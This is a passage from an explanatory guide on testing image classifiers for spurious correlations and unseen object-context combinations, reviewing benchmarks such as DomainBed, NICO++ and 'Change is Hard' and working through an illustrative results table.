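
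Worst-group accuracy is also biased downward, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be lower than the true minimum. If eight cells of 50 images each have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured score will average about 72%. With 360 such cells, it will average about 62%. A benchmark with more cells can therefore look harder even when the classifier has not changed. The tester can use half of the test images to find the worst cell and the other half to measure the classifier's accuracy on that cell. This removes the downward bias for the chosen cell, although it may not be the cell with the lowest true accuracy.

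These errors don't include variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds, and ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 69.1% with a reported spread of 4.7 points. Comparing a single run of each method could easily rank the methods in the wrong order.

### Compare with ERM on the same encoder

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) shows why the baseline should be tuned as carefully as the new method. It introduced DomainBed, a common testing program with seven datasets, and compared nine methods under the same conditions. Each dataset covers several *domains*, such as picture styles or locations, so the tests are mostly about new contexts. Carefully tuned ERM matched the best published results on all seven datasets, which suggests that earlier comparisons had used a weak version of it.

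A fair baseline uses the same encoder, image size and number of tuning attempts as the method being tested. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each of the 20 methods they compared. Zhao and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 transformer for their own method but took the baseline scores from the original papers where they could. In such a comparison, the method's apparent advantage may come from the encoder.

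Changing the pretraining data can raise worst-group accuracy by 33 points without any debiasing. Yang and colleagues used ERM to train the same type of transformer on Waterbirds, starting from models pretrained on three different image collections. Worst-group accuracy was 49.4% with ImageNet's standard 1.2 million images, 69.9% with its larger version of 14 million, and 82.7% with 3.6 billion Instagram photographs. Debiasing can even do worse than a plain linear classifier on the same features, as PRISM did on UrbanCars, so the tester should rerun that baseline instead of copying its score.

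### Keep the held-out combinations out of tuning

Most methods have settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop training. If the tester picks them by their accuracy on dogs on snow, the final score on dogs on snow will be too high, partly because of luck. Suppose 16 settings all have a true accuracy of 40% and are tested on 50 images of dogs on snow. If their scores were independent, the highest would average about 52%. Real settings share many errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller, and testing the chosen setting on fresh images would remove it.

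Using fresh images does not remove the other leak. The training set may leave open whether a classifier should rely on the snow or the animal, but validation photographs of dogs on snow settle it. Someone whose data contain no such photographs could not make the same choice.

In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the method of selecting models changed whether *Mixup* or ERM scored higher on NICO++. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, needs no context labels. It scored 42.7% to ERM's 37.6% when the researchers selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, but 30.0% to ERM's 35.0% when they selected by accuracy on the worst class in the validation set.

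They also measured the average cost of selecting models without looking at the test set.

| Selection rule, on validation images | Worst-group accuracy lost, 12 datasets | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 2.4 points | 5.3 points |
| Highest overall accuracy | 10.2 points | 7.1 points |

The first rule needs only class labels, so it is a sensible default. But it may hurt performance on unseen combinations more than the table shows, because the NICO++ validation set includes images of the combinations missing from training.

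Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. *PGrad* (2023) describes a common rule for DomainBed, which is to set aside 20% of the images from every training domain, try random settings and keep the model that does best on the held-out images. This keeps the test domain out of model selection, but the held-out images have the same correlations as the training set, so they may favour a classifier that relies on context.

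One compromise is to tune on other held-out combinations of object and context. The tester could remove images of sheep on snow from the training set, choose the settings that work best on them, then put them back and train the final classifier. The tester would use images of dogs on snow only in the final test. Tuning this way takes extra training runs, and the best settings for sheep may not suit dogs.

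### Look for the combination in the encoder's training data

To check whether a pretrained encoder has already seen dogs on snow, a tester can take four steps:

1. Identify the collection used for pretraining and whether outsiders can search it. ImageNet is searchable, for example, but OpenAI has not released the images behind its original CLIP.
2. Search the captions or labels for the class together with the context, including synonyms and breeds such as "husky", and inspect a sample of the results.
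3. Take a random sample of the collection's dog images and count those on snow, because captions often leave out the background.
4. Compare the test photographs with their nearest matches in the collection to find copies.

Such a search can confirm exposure more easily than rule it out. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen dog images shows snow, the true share is probably below 0.3%. But a collection with 10 million dog images could still contain nearly 30,000 that show snow.

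Testing the encoder zero-shot cannot replace searching its pretraining data. Jeon and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal language model, to name simple shapes, and its accuracy ranged from 49.01% to 86.42% depending on the wording of the prompt. A low score may therefore result from a poor prompt, and a high one may result from good generalisation instead of exposure during pretraining. If the pretraining data is not available to search, the tester can train a second network from scratch on the task's images. Otherwise, the tester can claim only that the contexts were "unseen in the task's training set".

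### Twenty-six methods under mixed shifts

Jeon and colleagues' main study compares 26 methods and models under three kinds of shift, as defined by Wiles and colleagues. Five of its datasets have labels for three context attributes, such as object colour, background colour and size. The researchers applied each shift to one attribute at a time (9 cases), each pair of shifts to two attributes (18 cases) and all three shifts to three attributes (6 cases). This makes 33 cases per dataset, or 165 across the five, and three real-world datasets bring the total to 168.

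| Shift in the study | Training data | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Each class has its own usual context, with 1% exceptions | Rare and unseen combinations |
| Low-data drift | Some contexts are scarce | Rare combinations |
| Unseen data shift | Some contexts are missing for every class | New contexts |

About 1% of the training images are exceptions, and the training sets are so small that many combinations have no images. Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn shapes, has only 65 training images in the spurious correlation cases, so about one is an exception. Four shapes and four colours give 12 unusual combinations, of which at least 11 are unseen. In dSprites, another set of drawn shapes, about 11 exceptions cover six unusual combinations, so most of those are rare rather than unseen. The study reports a single accuracy over a test set that contains all combinations equally.

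Spurious correlation was the hardest of the three shifts, and adding the others to it lowered accuracy very little. The table gives accuracies averaged over all 33 cases and five datasets, for networks trained from scratch and networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | What it does | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (ResNet-18) | Ordinary training | 62.43% | 81.53% |
| RandAugment | Distorts images at random | 71.47% | 85.28% |
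| AutoAugment | Distorts images by preset recipes | 69.65% | 85.85% |
| L2D | Learns to change image style | 66.42% | 82.63% |
| PnD | Detects biases with generalised cross-entropy | 68.15% | 77.67% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high loss | 63.26% | 81.23% |
| IRM | Penalises links that vary between environments | 59.83% | 80.27% |

PnD scored almost 6 points higher than ERM when trained from scratch but almost 4 points lower with pretraining, so a result on one encoder may not carry over to another. Jeon and colleagues report that the distortions helped under all three shifts and their mixtures when they trained from scratch. With pretraining, all but the standard ImageNet distortions still helped. They conclude that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others.

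The distortions may have worked partly because of which contexts were tested. RandAugment and AutoAugment change colours, and colour is the context in many of the cases with drawn shapes. Training on shapes in altered colours should make a network rely less on the original ones. Neither method replaces a snowy background with a grassy one, so the gain could be smaller for natural backgrounds.

The real-world datasets are camera-trap photographs, satellite images and tissue slides. With pretraining, AutoAugment averaged 70.29% on these and ResNet-18 with ERM averaged 61.64%, but this gap of almost 9 points may overstate AutoAugment's benefit. Jeon and colleagues state that every method used ResNet-18, but they report that AutoAugment used 11,640 MiB of memory on the camera-trap images, the same as the larger ResNet-50 and far more than ResNet-18's 3,274 MiB. If AutoAugment ran on ResNet-50,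 the right baseline is ResNet-50's 67.76% and the gain is about 2.5 points.

### Missing combinations in Change is Hard

Yang and colleagues' benchmark has 12 datasets, five of which vary the surroundings or another visible attribute in ordinary photographs. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy when no context labels were used for training or selection. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is the last-layer retraining described earlier. CRT also retrains the last layer, but on class-balanced training images, and ReWeightCRT balances the classes with weights.

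| Dataset | Condition | ERM | Two best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Rare combinations | 69.1% | DFR 89.0%, Mixup 77.5% |
| CelebA | Rare combinations | 57.6% | Class-balanced resampling 74.1%, DFR 73.7% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | Less common combinations | 82.1% | ReWeightCRT 85.1%, LDAM 83.6% |
| NICO++ | Mostly seen combinations, some unseen | 35.0% | DFR 38.0%, balanced softmax 35.6% |
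| ImageNet-9 with random backgrounds | A mixture of common, rare and unseen combinations | 76.8% | CRT 78.2%, class-balanced resampling 77.7% |

Several methods clearly beat ERM on rare combinations in Waterbirds and CelebA. LDAM and balanced softmax, which adjust the loss for unequal class sizes, made little difference in the other rows.

NICO++ is the most relevant dataset for dogs on snow. Its 60 classes and six contexts make 360 combinations, and the benchmark's target for each is 25 validation images and 50 test images. The two sets together are 791 images short of that target. No combination can be short by more than 75 images, so at least 11 had too few to fill both sets and are absent from training.

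The lowest scores on NICO++ probably come from combinations that are missing from the training set. CRT's lowest score, for example, was exactly 33.3% with all three seeds. That is impossible with 50 test images, since 16 correct answers make 32% and 17 make 34%. Only a combination with fewer than 75 images in total should have fewer than 50 in the test set, and the benchmark removes all of those from training. However, the combination behind CRT's score may have very few test images. With 12 images, a score of 33.3% would have a standard error of almost 14 points.

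Of the 16 methods that could run without context labels, only DFR and balanced softmax scored above ERM on NICO++, and both gains are smaller than ERM's reported spread of 4.1 points. DFR retrains the last layer on the validation set, so it had already seen the combinations missing from the training set. Balanced softmax gained 0.6 points, so the benchmark provides no good evidence that any of the methods helps with unseen combinations. However, the score is a minimum over many small cells, which could hide a modest improvement.

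Yang and colleagues balanced the training of the features and the last layer separately to see which part of the network was responsible. Under spurious correlation, balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points over ERM, while balancing the features lowered it by 0.3 points. On the datasets with missing attributes, each change lowered it by an average of 0.4 points. That average only partly concerns context, because one of the datasets, Living17, tests new subclasses of animals instead of new surroundings.

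The two studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether a method that helps with one shift also helps with another, probably because they tested different methods. Most of those in *Change is Hard* give more weight to scarce classes or difficult images, but reweighting cannot supply a combination that is missing from the training data. The most successful methods in Jeon and colleagues' study alter the images themselves, so they can weaken a colour cue even when no training images contradict it. Testing image distortions on held-out combinations in NICO++, with larger cells, would show whether that advantage extends to natural scenes.

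Papers on newer methods often still report the older kinds of score. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) selects a tenth of the training images and trains on those with ERM. Its main comparison reports average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, coloured digits, MetaShift and a version of UrbanCars. The method beat all the others except on Waterbirds, where one that used group labels did slightly better. Like reweighting, choosing a subset adds no images of combinations missing from the training set, so separate scores for unseen combinations would be especially informative here.

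### Reading an invented results table

Suppose a paper reports that its method raises average accuracy from 81.1% to 83.0% and worst-group accuracy from 48% to 72%. Its worst-group accuracy covers only the combinations that have training images. A tester gets the individual predictions, sorts them by condition and adds a control trained on restored data. All the figures are fictional.

| Test images | Number | ERM | New method | ERM, fully restored data |
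|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent combinations | 2,000 | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Rare combinations | 400 | 62% | 80% | 66% |
| Combinations missing from the original training set | 400 | 41% | 42% | 77% |
| New contexts | 200 | 70% | 71% | 72% |
| All images | 3,000 | 81.1% | 83.0% | 85.9% |

The new method gets 58 more images right than ERM. It gains 72 on rare combinations, 4 on missing combinations and 2 in new contexts, but loses 20 on frequent combinations. The improvement in both headline figures therefore comes from rare combinations, where the gain of 18 points on 400 images is far too large to be sampling error.

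On the missing combinations, the method corrected 30 of ERM's errors and made 26 new ones. The net gain of 1 point has a standard error of 1.9, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 5. In the control, ERM trained on such combinations gets 77% of these images right, so they are not especially hard. The method closed 1 point of a 36-point gap, and even a true gain of 5 points would close only about a seventh of it.

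The tester would then repeat the training with other seeds and other held-out combinations, since these figures come from one run and one split. If the pattern holds, the method is a good choice when the training set has a few photographs of every combination that matters. When a combination such as dogs on snow is missing entirely, it would be better to collect photographs of it.
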